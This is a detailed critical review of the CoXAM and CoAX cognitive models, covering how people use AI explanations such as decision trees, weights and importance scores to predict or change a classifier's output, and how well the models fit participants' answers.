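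### Can a fitted price explain anything?

CoXAM's approach to choosing strategies is an example of computational rationality, which researchers have also used to model typing on touchscreens, searching menus and crossing roads. Computational rationality treats imperfect accuracy as a sensible trade-off rather than a bias.

The danger is that fitting γ this way can make any behaviour look optimal. If someone in the Hybrid group traces the tree on wine, that choice is optimal for a γ above 0.014, and if they go by impressions, it is optimal for a γ below 0.014. Either way, the fitted γ only restates what the person did.

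Lieder and Griffiths (2020) provide a basis for a reply in *Resource-rational analysis*. They use optimality as a working assumption for building models. A researcher specifies the task, the strategies available to the mind and the cost of each, then works out which strategy would be best. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and tests the new version. The evidence therefore tests a particular set of limits and costs, not the general claim that people are rational.

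I find this reply convincing only where something other than the behaviour in question fixes the costs.

CoXAM meets this condition for its reading and calculation times, which come from earlier research on vision and arithmetic, but not for γ, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to each participant's answers together with κ and ν. The problem is clearest in the Rules group, which had only one forward strategy available. γ could therefore affect their answers only through effort, and more effort has the same effect on those answers as less noise.

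The model still rules out some strategies. When the tree is in view, doing arithmetic on mushrooms isn't sensible at any positive γ, because it is slower and less accurate than reading the tree. A person who regularly did the arithmetic anyway would be evidence against the model, unless they were unusually good at arithmetic or bad at reading trees. But the large study would probably miss such a person, because it used the model itself to infer strategies from people's answers. Asking people to think aloud would be a better way to find them.

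The existing data also allow a test of whether γ measures anything stable. The same participants did the forward and counterfactual tasks, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted γ separately for each task. If γ measures how a person values time, someone with a high γ in one task should usually have a high γ in the other. γ could change somewhat because people may be more eager to leave by the second half of a session, but participants should rank similarly in both tasks.

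A stronger test would set the price of time directly. *When time is money* did this, which is why it could detect a failure to adapt. Researchers could pay participants in the Hybrid condition 10 pence for each right answer and deduct a small amount for every second taken. A deduction of 0.14 pence per second would by itself bring γ to the break-even point on wine. If CoXAM is right, a larger deduction should move people from impressions to the tree on wine but should not move anyone away from the tree on mushrooms.

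## The availability heuristic: repeating an earlier answer when the task is hard

In the counterfactual task, people had to change a case so that the AI's output changed. Some students in the think-aloud study repeated a change they had made to an earlier case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call this the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the term in *Availability*, where they used it more broadly for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

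### Judging by what comes to mind

Judging by ease of recall often works, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to think of by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared first twice as often as third.

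In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group recalled, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

In a version of the letter experiment, Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accuracy, but the payment made no difference. This is a problem for the idea that people use the heuristic to save effort, since a reward should make them think harder. But people will think harder only if they suspect that their first answer is wrong, and these people may not have suspected that.

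The results also leave open what people were relying on. They may have noticed how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may simply have recalled more famous names and judged from those. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by asking 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Six examples were fairly easy to find and twelve were hard. The students then rated their own assertiveness from 1 to 10:

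| Type of example | After 6 examples | After 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Unassertive | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students felt less assertive after recalling twelve occasions when they had been assertive than after recalling six, presumably because the examples had been so hard to find. If they had judged by the content of what they recalled, they should have felt more assertive. The result fell just short of statistical significance with only nine or ten students in each group, but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students.

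In a third experiment, Schwarz and colleagues played music and told people that it made certain memories easier to recall. When people could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, the pattern reversed. Their average rating was 3.9 after six assertive examples and 4.8 after twelve, as if they now judged by the content of their memories. The groups were again very small. The blog Replication Index has questioned whether Schwarz's findings would replicate, and the role of ease was still unsettled enough for Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) to conduct a meta-analysis of it.

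In CoXAM, activation determines which earlier change a simulated user recalls, but the user does not treat easy recall as a sign that the change is right. If real people do, they may be more confident in a repeated answer than the model would suggest.

### When the shortcut makes sense

Relying on a recent memory usually works because, as Anderson and Schooler noted, people often need again what they needed recently. In *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference*, Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog (2012) compare memory to a word processor's list of recent files, which saves the user from searching through folders.

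They also argue, as Schooler and Hertwig did in 2005, that forgetting improves some shortcuts. One is the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognises only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. Someone who never forgot a city's name would often recognise both and could not use this rule. Another is the fluency heuristic, in which a person picks whichever city they recognise faster. In simulations with ACT-R, the theory of memory behind CoXAM, forgetting made the difference in speed easier to detect.

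Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) defend a different feature of availability, the tendency of extreme events to come to mind too readily. Someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes of a decision should give extra attention to the most important ones, because overlooking a rare disaster could badly distort the decision. This argument does not support repeating an earlier change to a wine, because nothing extreme is at stake, but the argument from recency does if the next case resembles the last.

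### Working backwards from an output

A person predicts an output by following the explanation from a given case to a single answer. To change an output, they start with the answer they want and work out which attribute to change, in which direction and by how much. Several changes may work, and some attributes may be unable to change the output at all.

CoXAM includes three ways of doing this besides repeating an earlier change. In inverse calculation, the person works out the total S of a Weights explanation and divides it by the factor w of one attribute. The change that brings the total to zero is

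change = −S ÷ w

The person then goes slightly further, by a margin ε, to reach the other side. The made-up wine from earlier has a total of 27, so a person can make the total negative with slightly more than any one of these changes:

| Attribute | Factor | Change needed | Share of the attribute's range | Chance of choosing it in CoXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 20 | −1.35 | 50% | 6% |
| Vinegar taint | −200 | +0.135 | 31% | 63% |
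| Sulphates | 100 | −0.27 | 77% | 31% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues listed these ranges in their tutorial. The last column follows from their assumption that the chance of choosing an attribute is proportional to the size of its factor, which they based on students' tendency to pick the attribute with the largest factor. But the size of a factor depends on the unit. If the screen showed vinegar taint in milligrams rather than grams, its factor would shrink from −200 to −0.2 and simulated users would almost never choose it, even though the wine and the AI would be the same.

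Inverse feature attribution replaces the factors with the person's impressions of how strongly each attribute counts. Suppose the wine's standardised values are 1.5 for alcohol, −0.5 for vinegar taint and 0.5 for sulphates, and the impressions are still at their starting values of +1, −1 and +1. Multiplying each value by its impression and adding the results gives 2.5, so the person lowers alcohol by slightly more than 2.5 units. If experience has raised the impression of alcohol to 2, the total is 4 and a drop of slightly more than 2 units is enough. People do not do this sum consciously. One student described picking the attribute that had always mattered most and changing it "until [I think] the prediction flips".

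This strategy also works from memory, unlike inverse calculation, where the person would have to recall every factor and do the sum in their head. None of the students managed inverse calculation with the factors hidden, so CoXAM makes it available only when the factors are on the screen.

With a Rules explanation, the person can use node threshold crossing, which means choosing a node on the case's path through the tree and moving the attribute just past that node's threshold. Students usually chose the top or bottom node. The label next to the bottom node is usually the opposite one, so crossing that threshold normally changes the tree's answer. The top threshold is easier to remember, but crossing it sends the case down another branch, which may end in the same label. CoXAM lets simulated users prefer any depth, with some randomness around that depth.

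The margin ε is important in the results, but the paper's formulas apply it incorrectly. In the formula for inverse calculation, the margin always lowers the attribute, so a user who needs to raise vinegar taint by 0.135 would not raise it enough. The formula for the tree has an extra minus sign, which moves the value away from the threshold. The descriptions above follow the paper's text rather than its formulas.

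### Repeating an earlier change

The availability heuristic avoids all of this work by repeating an earlier change. CoXAM stores each change a simulated user makes as a memory, labelled with the output the user was aiming for. When the user next wants Type 1, the model retrieves a change that was meant to produce Type 1, and the user repeats it. Which change is retrieved depends on its activation, which is based on how recently and how often the user has used it.

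A habit can build quickly this way. Suppose a person lowered the sulphates to get Type 1 on three trials, 30, 90 and 150 seconds ago, and that repeating a change counts as another use of the same memory, whether or not the change worked. With a retrieval threshold of −1 and the same memory noise as in the earlier examples (s = 0.3), they have a 50% chance of recalling the change now. If they repeat it now, they have about a 70% chance of recalling it half a minute later. They have only a 3% chance of recalling a change they made once, a minute ago.

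A repeated change fails when the new case needs a larger one. Lowering alcohol by 1.4 points subtracts 28 from the total. This is enough for the wine with a total of 27 and would be enough for one with a total of 10, but a wine with a total of 60 would stay at Type 2. Large changes are therefore safer to reuse than small ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change the attribute "just enough", which made their earlier changes less useful for later cases.

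Repeating an earlier answer is much narrower than Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic, because the person does not estimate how common or likely anything is. The closest case in their paper is a clinician who assesses a patient's risk by recalling one memorable earlier patient. Poses and Anthony (1991), cited in the reference entry *availability heuristic*, found that doctors were more likely to diagnose a condition they had recently seen.

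The clinician considers how similar the two patients are, but CoXAM's simulated users ignore the wine in front of them, apart from the output they want to produce. Mehlhorn (2011), in *Cognitive Models of Decision Making*, says that how easily a diagnosis comes to mind depends on both its past usefulness and its fit with the symptoms in view. CoXAM includes past usefulness but almost entirely leaves out fit with the current case. A person who thinks "this wine is like the last one, so I'll do the same again" uses a better strategy than the one in the model.

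### How often the changes worked

Participants succeeded on wine 43.6% of the time with Weights and 26.8% with Rules. These rates are lower than in the forward task, but guessing in the forward task is right 50% of the time, and a random change to a wine might not succeed that often.

The table shows how often each strategy changed the AI's output, and how often it changed the explanation's output, for CoXAM's simulated users when they could see the explanation.

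| Strategy | Wine: AI | Wine: explanation | Mushrooms: AI | Mushrooms: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier change | 20.9% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 43.0% |
| Inverse calculation | 47.3% | 57.0% | 48.9% | 69.5% |
| Inverse feature attribution | 50.3% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Node threshold crossing | 33.2% | 61.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

Including trials without the explanation, repeating a change worked 21% to 33% of the time and the other strategies 29% to 50%.

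Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute people's low accuracy in this task to the difficulty of reasoning backwards, but that can be only part of the reason. CoXAM's inverse calculation failed on more than half of the trials, even though its arithmetic has no noise here. Participants with Weights on wine were almost as accurate as inverse calculation, at 43.6%.

A bigger problem is that the explanations are least reliable near the point where the AI's output changes, which is where this task relies on them most. Each explanation agreed with the AI on 90% of the original cases, but many of those were probably far from that point. A person who changes an attribute "just enough" puts the case right beside the explanation's boundary, and the AI's boundary may be somewhere else. If the tree switches at sulphates of 0.5 and the AI switches at 0.45, lowering the sulphates to 0.49 changes the tree's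 answer but not the AI's.

The simulations support this account. Crossing a threshold in the wine tree changed the tree's own output 61.3% of the time but the AI's only 33.2% of the time. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues increased the margin ε, accuracy rose for every strategy. Real participants with Rules made smaller changes than the others, probably because the tree gave them an exact number to aim for, and that precision may have hurt their accuracy.

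### The 43% estimate

CoXAM attributes about 43% of the Rules group's trials on both data sets to the availability heuristic, along with a substantial share of the Weights group's trials.

Reusing earlier changes explains little of the Rules group's poor result on wine. If 43% of trials used the heuristic and the rest used threshold crossing, the accuracies above and their equivalents without the explanation give an average of about 28%, close to the observed 26.8%. Threshold crossing on every trial would have given only about 31%. The heuristic therefore lowered the group's accuracy by three or four percentage points, while the gap between Rules and Weights was almost 17 points. This calculation is approximate because the paper reports the heuristic's accuracy only for all explanation types combined.

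The 43% is also inferred from which attribute people changed and by how much, so some of these people may have been crossing a threshold rather than repeating an earlier answer. One student noticed that changing the attribute at the top of the tree would work for every case. Someone who follows that plan keeps changing the same attribute in the same direction, as someone repeating an earlier answer would. But a person crossing a threshold of 11% alcohol stops near 11% whatever the wine started at, while a person repeating a change moves the slider by the same amount each time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to the size of the changes as well as the choice of attribute, which helps to separate the two strategies, though they would still look alike for wines with similar starting values.

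### Why people might reuse a change that usually fails

Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that simulated users chose the heuristic because it was fast. The value equation, which subtracts the price of time from the chance of success, shows how high the price γ must be for this to make sense. The paper gives no times for the counterfactual strategies, but its allowance of one second per reading provides a rough estimate. Crossing a threshold at the bottom of a three-level tree means reading three values and three thresholds, which takes six seconds. Going by impressions means reading six values, which also takes six. If repeating a change requires no reading, the break-even prices are as follows:

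| Alternative to repeating a change | Accuracy given up | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, crossing a threshold | 12.3 points | 0.021 |
| Wine, going by impressions | 29.4 points | 0.049 |
| Mushrooms, crossing a threshold | 16.3 points | 0.027 |
| Mushrooms, going by impressions | 12.2 points | 0.020 |

On wine, someone with a γ of 0.03 should therefore repeat changes with the tree but not with weights. In a two-level tree, the full path takes only four readings, and the break-even γ for wine rises to about 0.031.

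Time explains the Hybrid group's behaviour less well. CoXAM's simulated users in this group strongly preferred threshold crossing, although it was 17 points less accurate on the wine data than going by impressions. At a γ of 0.02, threshold crossing would have to save almost nine seconds to make up for that loss. Perhaps participants trusted the tree because it gave them a definite number, and nothing in the session showed them that the number was often wrong.

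Participants got no feedback in this task, so someone who repeated a failing change forty times could not learn that it was failing. The simulated users had more information, because their controller receives each strategy's success rate so far.

A mistaken belief about how often repeating a change works could distort the fitted weight on time, γ. Suppose a participant with Rules on wine believes that repeating a change works 30% of the time, when the true figure is 20.9%. They expect to lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy rather than 12, so they find repeating worthwhile at any γ above roughly 0.005. The model uses the true figure and can explain the same behaviour only with a γ above 0.02, so it would attribute the effect of the mistaken belief to a stronger preference for saving time.

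Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the tasks adds to the uncertainty. Participants eager to finish the second session would repeat earlier answers more often, but practice from the first session would make the better strategies easier to use. People who see an explanation for the first time could therefore repeat earlier answers more or less often than these participants did.

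## Predicting from remembered cases, and misreading importance scores

CoXAM's simulated users repeat an earlier change without checking whether the earlier wine resembles the new one. CoAX, the second model from the same group, relies mainly on comparing new cases with remembered ones. It covers importance and attribution scores, which differ from case to case, so people have no fixed tree or list of factors to memorise and mainly remember the cases themselves.

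### Judging a case by the ones it resembles

Psychologists call this instance-based learning. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere proposed it in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making* (2003) as a theory of how people learn to make decisions in changing situations, such as running a water purification plant. As *SpeedyIBL* (2021) describes it, a person stores each experience as a situation, an action and a measure of how well the action turned out. In a new situation, the person values each action by its past results, giving the most weight to the experiences they are most likely to recall. A model of this kind in *Instance-based Learning* predicts people's behaviour in three tasks that involve repeated choices between two options.

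CoAX stores something simpler, a past case together with the AI's output for it. The similarity S between a new case and a remembered one is

S = e^(−αd + A), where A = −0.5 ln t

Here d is the distance between the two cases' attribute values, and α sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A is the activation of the memory, and t is the time since the person stored it. The person recalls only cases whose activation is at least κ, the retrieval threshold. These cases then vote:

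P(Type 2) = total S of the recalled Type 2 cases ÷ total S of all recalled cases

Since e^A equals 1 ÷ √t, older cases get less of a vote. Suppose α is 10 and a person has seen three wines:

| Remembered wine | AI's output | Distance from the new wine | Age | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type 2 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.074 |
| B | Type 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.025 |
| C | Type 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.037 |

If the person recalls all three, the probability of answering Type 2 is 54%. If κ is −2, wine C is too old to recall, and the probability rises to 75%. Forgetting can therefore change an answer as well as make it less reliable.

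The memory model here is cruder than CoXAM's. Activation has no noise, and recalling a case does not refresh it, so the person always forgets a case once t exceeds e^(−2κ). Bin Rawshan and colleagues searched for each participant's κ between −2.8 and −1.5, so cases last between about 270 and 20 units of time.

The CoAX paper does not state the unit of t, and the choice greatly changes how much participants would remember. They learned from ten examples and then answered 36 test questions, which probably took around ten minutes. If t is in seconds, even someone with the best memory in this range forgets every example within four and a half minutes and has nothing to recall for the rest of the test. If t counts trials, anyone with a κ below about −1.9 remembers all ten examples to the end. That would include a typical participant, since the average fitted values were between −2.3 and −2.6.

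Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that simulated accuracy fell as κ rose, which suggests that forgetting played some part. But the fitted values are also hard to interpret because their reported standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.5, while values confined to a range 1.3 wide can't have a standard deviation above 0.65. Either the range or the standard deviations are probably misprinted.

### Four strategies and one mistake

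Gonzalez (2023) describes instance-based learning theory as precise in some respects and vague in others. Anyone applying it to explanations must decide which parts of a case and its explanation a person stores and compares. Bin Rawshan and colleagues based these decisions on interviews with 20 undergraduates, who thought aloud while predicting an AI's output. Each student used two of three displays: no scores, importance scores or attribution scores.

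Students without scores tried to work out which attributes mattered in general and ignored the others. One settled on vinegar taint and said, "I'm ignoring the rest". CoAX models this by ranking attributes according to how well they separate the remembered Type 1 cases from the Type 2 cases. For each attribute, it divides the difference between the two types' averages by the standard error of that difference. It then compares cases only on the top few attributes.

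Importance scores led some students to choose different attributes for each case. They looked at the attributes with the longest bars and tried to recall a case with similar values on them. For one wine, a student picked alcohol and sulphates and answered Type 2 after remembering "similar values" in an earlier example. If the next wine had long bars for vinegar taint and pH, the same student would try to recall a wine with similar values on those two instead.

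Other students added up the scores. With attribution scores this is easy because the colour of each bar shows which output it supports. One student simply noticed that "there is more blue". With importance scores, the person has to supply the direction of each attribute from memory. CoAX writes this as

P(Type 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ζ × total)), where total = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …

Each a is an importance score, and each y is +1 if the person recalls that such a value goes with Type 2 and −1 if they recall Type 1. The parameter ζ sets how strongly the total affects the answer. Suppose the scores are 0.4 for alcohol, 0.2 for sulphates and 0.1 for pH, and the AI's output is Type 2. With ζ at 2.8, about the average fitted value, someone who correctly recalls that all three values go with Type 2 has an 88% chance of answering Type 2. The chance falls to 70% if they get only sulphates wrong.

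This sum has a shortcut. The importance display gave a score of zero to any attribute that counted against the AI's output, so every visible bar supported the same answer. A person who was sure which answer one of those visible attributes supported could have inferred the AI's answer from it alone. But the tutorial, as printed in the paper, said only that the bars showed how important each attribute was to the prediction. Participants had no way of knowing that a missing bar might belong to an attribute that counted against the prediction.

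Some students used a fourth strategy, which is a mistake. They looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the attribute values. One student answered Type 1 "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol". CoAX models this strategy by treating the scores as if they were the attributes and recalling cases with similar scores.

An importance score shows how much an attribute mattered but not whether its value was high or low. Suppose the AI calls one wine Type 2 mainly because it has 13% alcohol, and another Type 1 mainly because it has 9%. Alcohol could have a score of 0.4 in both cases. A person who matches cases by their scores would think these wines were alike, although the AI gave them opposite labels. The pattern of scores may still contain some information, for instance if vinegar taint tends to matter most in Type 1 wines, but the person is ignoring the attribute values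 that would distinguish the two types.

Other studies also found that people misread scores. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants understood feature importance relatively well, but that easily understood explanations were also likely to be over-interpreted. For example, people tended to assume that the attributes in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones, which such an explanation does not show. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), one user of SHAP charts complained of "too many bars and numbers". The study also notes that the SHAP chart drew a long bar for every attribute even when all the contributions were low. Comparing bar lengths between cases in such a chart is misleading even for someone who knows what the bars mean.

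### What people learned from the scores

In the main study, 335 people recruited through Prolific predicted an AI's output with importance scores, attribution scores or no scores. Another 165 failed a comprehension test and did not take part. Each participant worked with one of three data sets: wine quality, adult income (age, education, marriage, sex and capital gains) or forest cover (elevation, shade and similar measurements). Every case had five attributes.

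Participants completed two sessions, each beginning with ten training cases. They answered these first without the scores, then with them, and then saw the AI's output. They then answered 18 test cases with the scores and 18 without, in random order and with no feedback. The table shows how often their answers matched the AI's.

| Group and test | Adult income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
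| Attribution, scores in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Attribution, scores hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance, scores in view | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance, scores hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Never saw scores | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

A person can come close to the AI's output by adding up the attribution scores shown as bars on the screen, without knowing anything about forests. This may be why accuracy was highest on forest cover, the only data set with SHAP scores. SHAP scores plus a constant add up exactly to the AI's output, whereas the LIME scores used for the other two data sets only approximate it.

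The test with hidden scores is therefore a better measure of what people learned about the AI. On forest cover, they seem to have learned nothing from the scores, since those who had trained with them did no better than those who had never seen any. On adult income, they appear to have kept much of the benefit. People already have some idea of how education or capital gains relate to income, and two of the five attributes, sex and marriage, are simple categories. It is presumably easier to remember which way these attributes shift the AI's prediction than which way hillside shade does.

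Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people who trained with either kind of score did significantly better without them than people who had never had any. But the difference was significant in only one of their six comparisons, the one for importance scores on the wine data. Even the 11-point gap on the adult income data was not significant. The researchers assigned four people to importance scores and two to attributions for every one who got no scores. Only about 16 people per data set, on average, never saw any scores, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

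In the CoXAM study, by contrast, hiding the factors did not clearly lower the Weights group's accuracy. People can reuse a remembered factor for any wine, but they have to work out how a remembered attribution score would change for the next one. One student tried this with pH, recalling that a value of 3.9 had been "very negative" and reasoning that a middling value should be less so. The Weights group also had 40 trials with feedback, compared with ten in each CoAX session, so the type of explanation may not account for all of the difference.

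### Ignoring an explanation on the screen

Bin Rawshan and colleagues could not ask hundreds of people to think aloud, so they fitted each strategy to a participant's answers and assigned the one that fitted best. These are the shares with importance scores in view, across the three data sets:

| Strategy | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Adding up the scores | 37–39% |
| Comparing a fixed few attributes, ignoring the scores | 22–35% |
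| Comparing the attributes marked important | 18–37% |
| Treating the scores as attribute values | 3–7% |

The mistaken strategy was rare, but in between a fifth and a third of sessions, participants seemed to ignore the scores. One student said in an interview that they had used the importance scores a good deal at first but gave up on them because "sometimes it was wrong anyway". When attribution scores were visible, every participant with an identifiable strategy added them up. When the scores were removed, only 32% to 65% continued to reason that way, and the rest relied on a small, fixed set of attributes.

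Random guessing was the best fit for a further 14.2% of participants, who are excluded from the shares above. Some of them were probably not trying. Others may have used an unlisted strategy, or used a listed one inconsistently. The fitting procedure penalises a strategy for each adjustable parameter, and guessing has none, so guessing tends to be the best fit when the answers are noisy.

The other labels are uncertain too. If alcohol and sulphates have the longest bars for most wines, someone who follows the bars will give nearly the same answers as someone who always looks at alcohol and sulphates. When people saw importance scores, adding them up was the most accurate strategy. This result is partly circular, because people who often match the AI will tend to fit whichever strategy best reproduces its output.

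*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people skip explanations. The study analysed 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In a later round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of those shown it, 87% did not follow it, although they had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

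They were not simply careless. They presumably hurried on the easy cases, since final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. They also took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer, and it agreed every time they saw the hidden instruction. A cost-benefit account would predict that people skip an explanation of an answer they already accept, because it has little to offer them.

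Reading for longer did not clearly help people judge whether the AI was right. They spent about four times as long on their final choice with a written explanation as with none, and were more willing to switch to the AI's answer. But people with no experience of AI who read a written explanation switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

Eye tracking shows a similar pattern among professionals. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, had 19 intensive-care doctors choose drug doses for a simulated patient before and after seeing AI advice. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe (962 looks against 704), but nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation got about 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but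 the study was too small to confirm this difference. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also found that unsafe advice attracted more attention but the explanations beside it did not.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were judging, without significantly changing how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a different kind of explanation in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Fifty-six people with clinical training looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and half could open a card with instructions on which part of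 the image to check and what to look for. When the AI was wrong, this group moved their eyes between its output and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the image. The card made the evidence easier to find, much as the highlighted route did in the maze experiments.

### Effort without a price on time

CoAX can identify people who seem to ignore the scores, but it doesn't explain why they do so. It assigns a strategy after the fact and has no equivalent of γ, CoXAM's penalty for each second of thinking. It represents effort only through memory limits and the number of attributes a person compares, which averaged between 2.3 and 3.8 of the five, depending on the strategy. A simulated user in CoXAM considers fewer attributes when γ is higher, whereas CoAX treats that number as a fitted trait, and changing it had no consistent effect on accuracy.

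CoXAM's value equation suggests one possible reason for ignoring the scores. People with importance scores in view were 4.1 percentage points more accurate on wine than people who never had scores, 3.7 points on forest cover and 11.7 on adult income. At a γ of 0.014, the break-even value in the earlier wine example, these gains justify spending about 3, 3 and 8 seconds per case. CoXAM allows one second per score, so reading five takes five seconds. The scores would therefore be worth reading only on adult income.

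The strategy shares partly fit this explanation. On adult income, following the attributes marked important was more common than ignoring the scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest instead that familiarity with the subject helped people focus on different attributes in different cases, and both explanations could be true. The calculation is also rough because the group averages include people who ignored the scores, so they probably understate the gain for those who used them.

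The two models could be combined. Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose adding remembered examples to CoXAM and using computational rationality to determine which ones a person retrieves. Such a model could predict how many people would start using importance scores if the bars were quicker to read. With CoAX alone, researchers would have to rerun the study and fit CoAX to the new answers.

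## How well the models fit people's answers

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used participants' answers to infer their strategies and memory limits, so these inferences are only as reliable as the models' fit to those answers.

### Scoring a model answer by answer

Both models give a probability for each answer a person might choose. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) adds up −ln p over all trials, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. A chosen answer that the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22, and one it gave 20% adds 1.61, so a lower total means a better fit. A model that gave every answer a probability of 50% would score 40 × ln 2, or 27.7, on 40 questions with two possible answers.

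A model with more adjustable parameters can fit accidents in the data as well as real patterns. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for this:

BIC = 2 × NLL + k ln n

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of answers. With 40 answers, each parameter adds 3.7 to the BIC, so it must reduce the NLL by more than about 1.8 to lower the BIC overall. A coin-toss model has no parameters and a BIC of 55.5.

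Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM separately to each person's 40 forward answers by adjusting the retrieval threshold κ, the opportunity cost γ and the diffusion noise ν. They searched for values using Gaussian process optimisation, which involves trying a few settings, estimating how the fit varies between them and using that estimate to choose which settings to try next.

CoXAM was compared with three simpler models of how people answer. One follows the decision tree from the explanation, and another follows the weighted sum. Both include some random guessing, set by a smoothing parameter. The third, nearest neighbours, does not use the explanation and copies the AI's output for the most similar earlier cases. The table gives the average BIC per participant, where lower is better.

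| Group | CoXAM | Tree | Weighted sum | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, Rules | 48.8 | 57.3 | – | 66.8 |
| Wine, Weights | 50.9 | – | 59.7 | 67.6 |
| Wine, Hybrid | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 67.2 |
| Mushrooms, Rules | 52.5 | 47.1 | – | 55.4 |
| Mushrooms, Weights | 54.1 | – | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| Mushrooms, Hybrid | 52.7 | 63.1 | 74.7 | 61.8 |

CoXAM has the best score in five of the six groups, but the alternatives score poorly. A coin toss, which the paper does not include, would score 55.5, better than almost every alternative in the table. CoXAM beats the coin toss by 1.4 to 6.7 points. On a typical trial, CoXAM gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 58% to 62%.

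The stand-ins also seem to have been poorly tuned. With enough smoothing, the tree or the weighted sum becomes a coin toss, which has an NLL of 27.7. Neither should exceed that if the smoothing is fitted to each person, but the weighted sum has an NLL of 37.0 for the Weights group on mushrooms. Proper tuning would have lowered its BIC to 59.1 or less, which might still be worse than CoXAM's 54.1.

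The exception in the table is the Rules group on mushrooms, where the plain tree beats CoXAM by 5.4 points. CoXAM has a slightly better NLL (20.7 against 21.7), but the improvement is too small to offset its two extra parameters. Yet the tree can't fully explain this group's answers, because it makes errors at the same rate whether or not the explanation is visible, and the group's accuracy fell by 15 points when the explanation was hidden. Forty answers per person are probably too few to justify a separate memory parameter for each person. A hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's parameters together and assumes that people are somewhat alike, would make better use of the data.

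### What a correlation of averages can hide

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used the fitted parameters to simulate participants. They compared the simulated participants' average accuracy with real people's in 12 conditions (two data sets, three groups, explanation shown or hidden). The correlation was .91 and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. The match is close, given that the human averages they report range from about 64% to 79%.

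However, the parameters had already been fitted to the same people's answers. The 12 averages depend on 1,020 fitted parameters, three for each of 340 participants, and the correlation includes no penalty for them. A stricter test would fit the model to some of the trials and predict the rest, or predict how people would do with an explanation they had not yet seen.

Averages also don't show which cases people get wrong. For example, a model with one parameter could assume that each person gives the AI's answer at a fixed personal rate. Someone who was right on 70% of trials would then have a 70% chance of being right on every case, easy or hard. With separate rates for trials with and without the explanation, the model would reproduce all 12 averages perfectly without describing any reasoning.

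Even the one-parameter version, which uses only how often each person was right, is hard to beat. If half of the trials hid the explanation, its average BIC for the Rules group would be at most about 51.6 on mushrooms and 53.0 on wine (lower is better). CoXAM scores 52.5 on mushrooms and 48.8 on wine. It seems to capture something about which wine cases people get wrong, but on mushrooms its BIC is worse than the one-parameter version's.

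### The missing penalty in the counterfactual task

In the counterfactual task, CoXAM has to predict which of six attributes a person will change and by how much. Its simulated averages matched people's average success less closely in this task, with a correlation of .72 and a typical error of 5.5 points. That correlation means the simulated averages account for about half of the variation between the conditions.

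Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM's account of which attribute people choose with random choice and with a baseline that uses SHAP scores. The SHAP baseline assumes that people choose attributes in proportion to their overall importance to the AI. It has no fitted parameters, while CoXAM has three in this task: κ, γ and the margin ε by which people overshoot the boundary.

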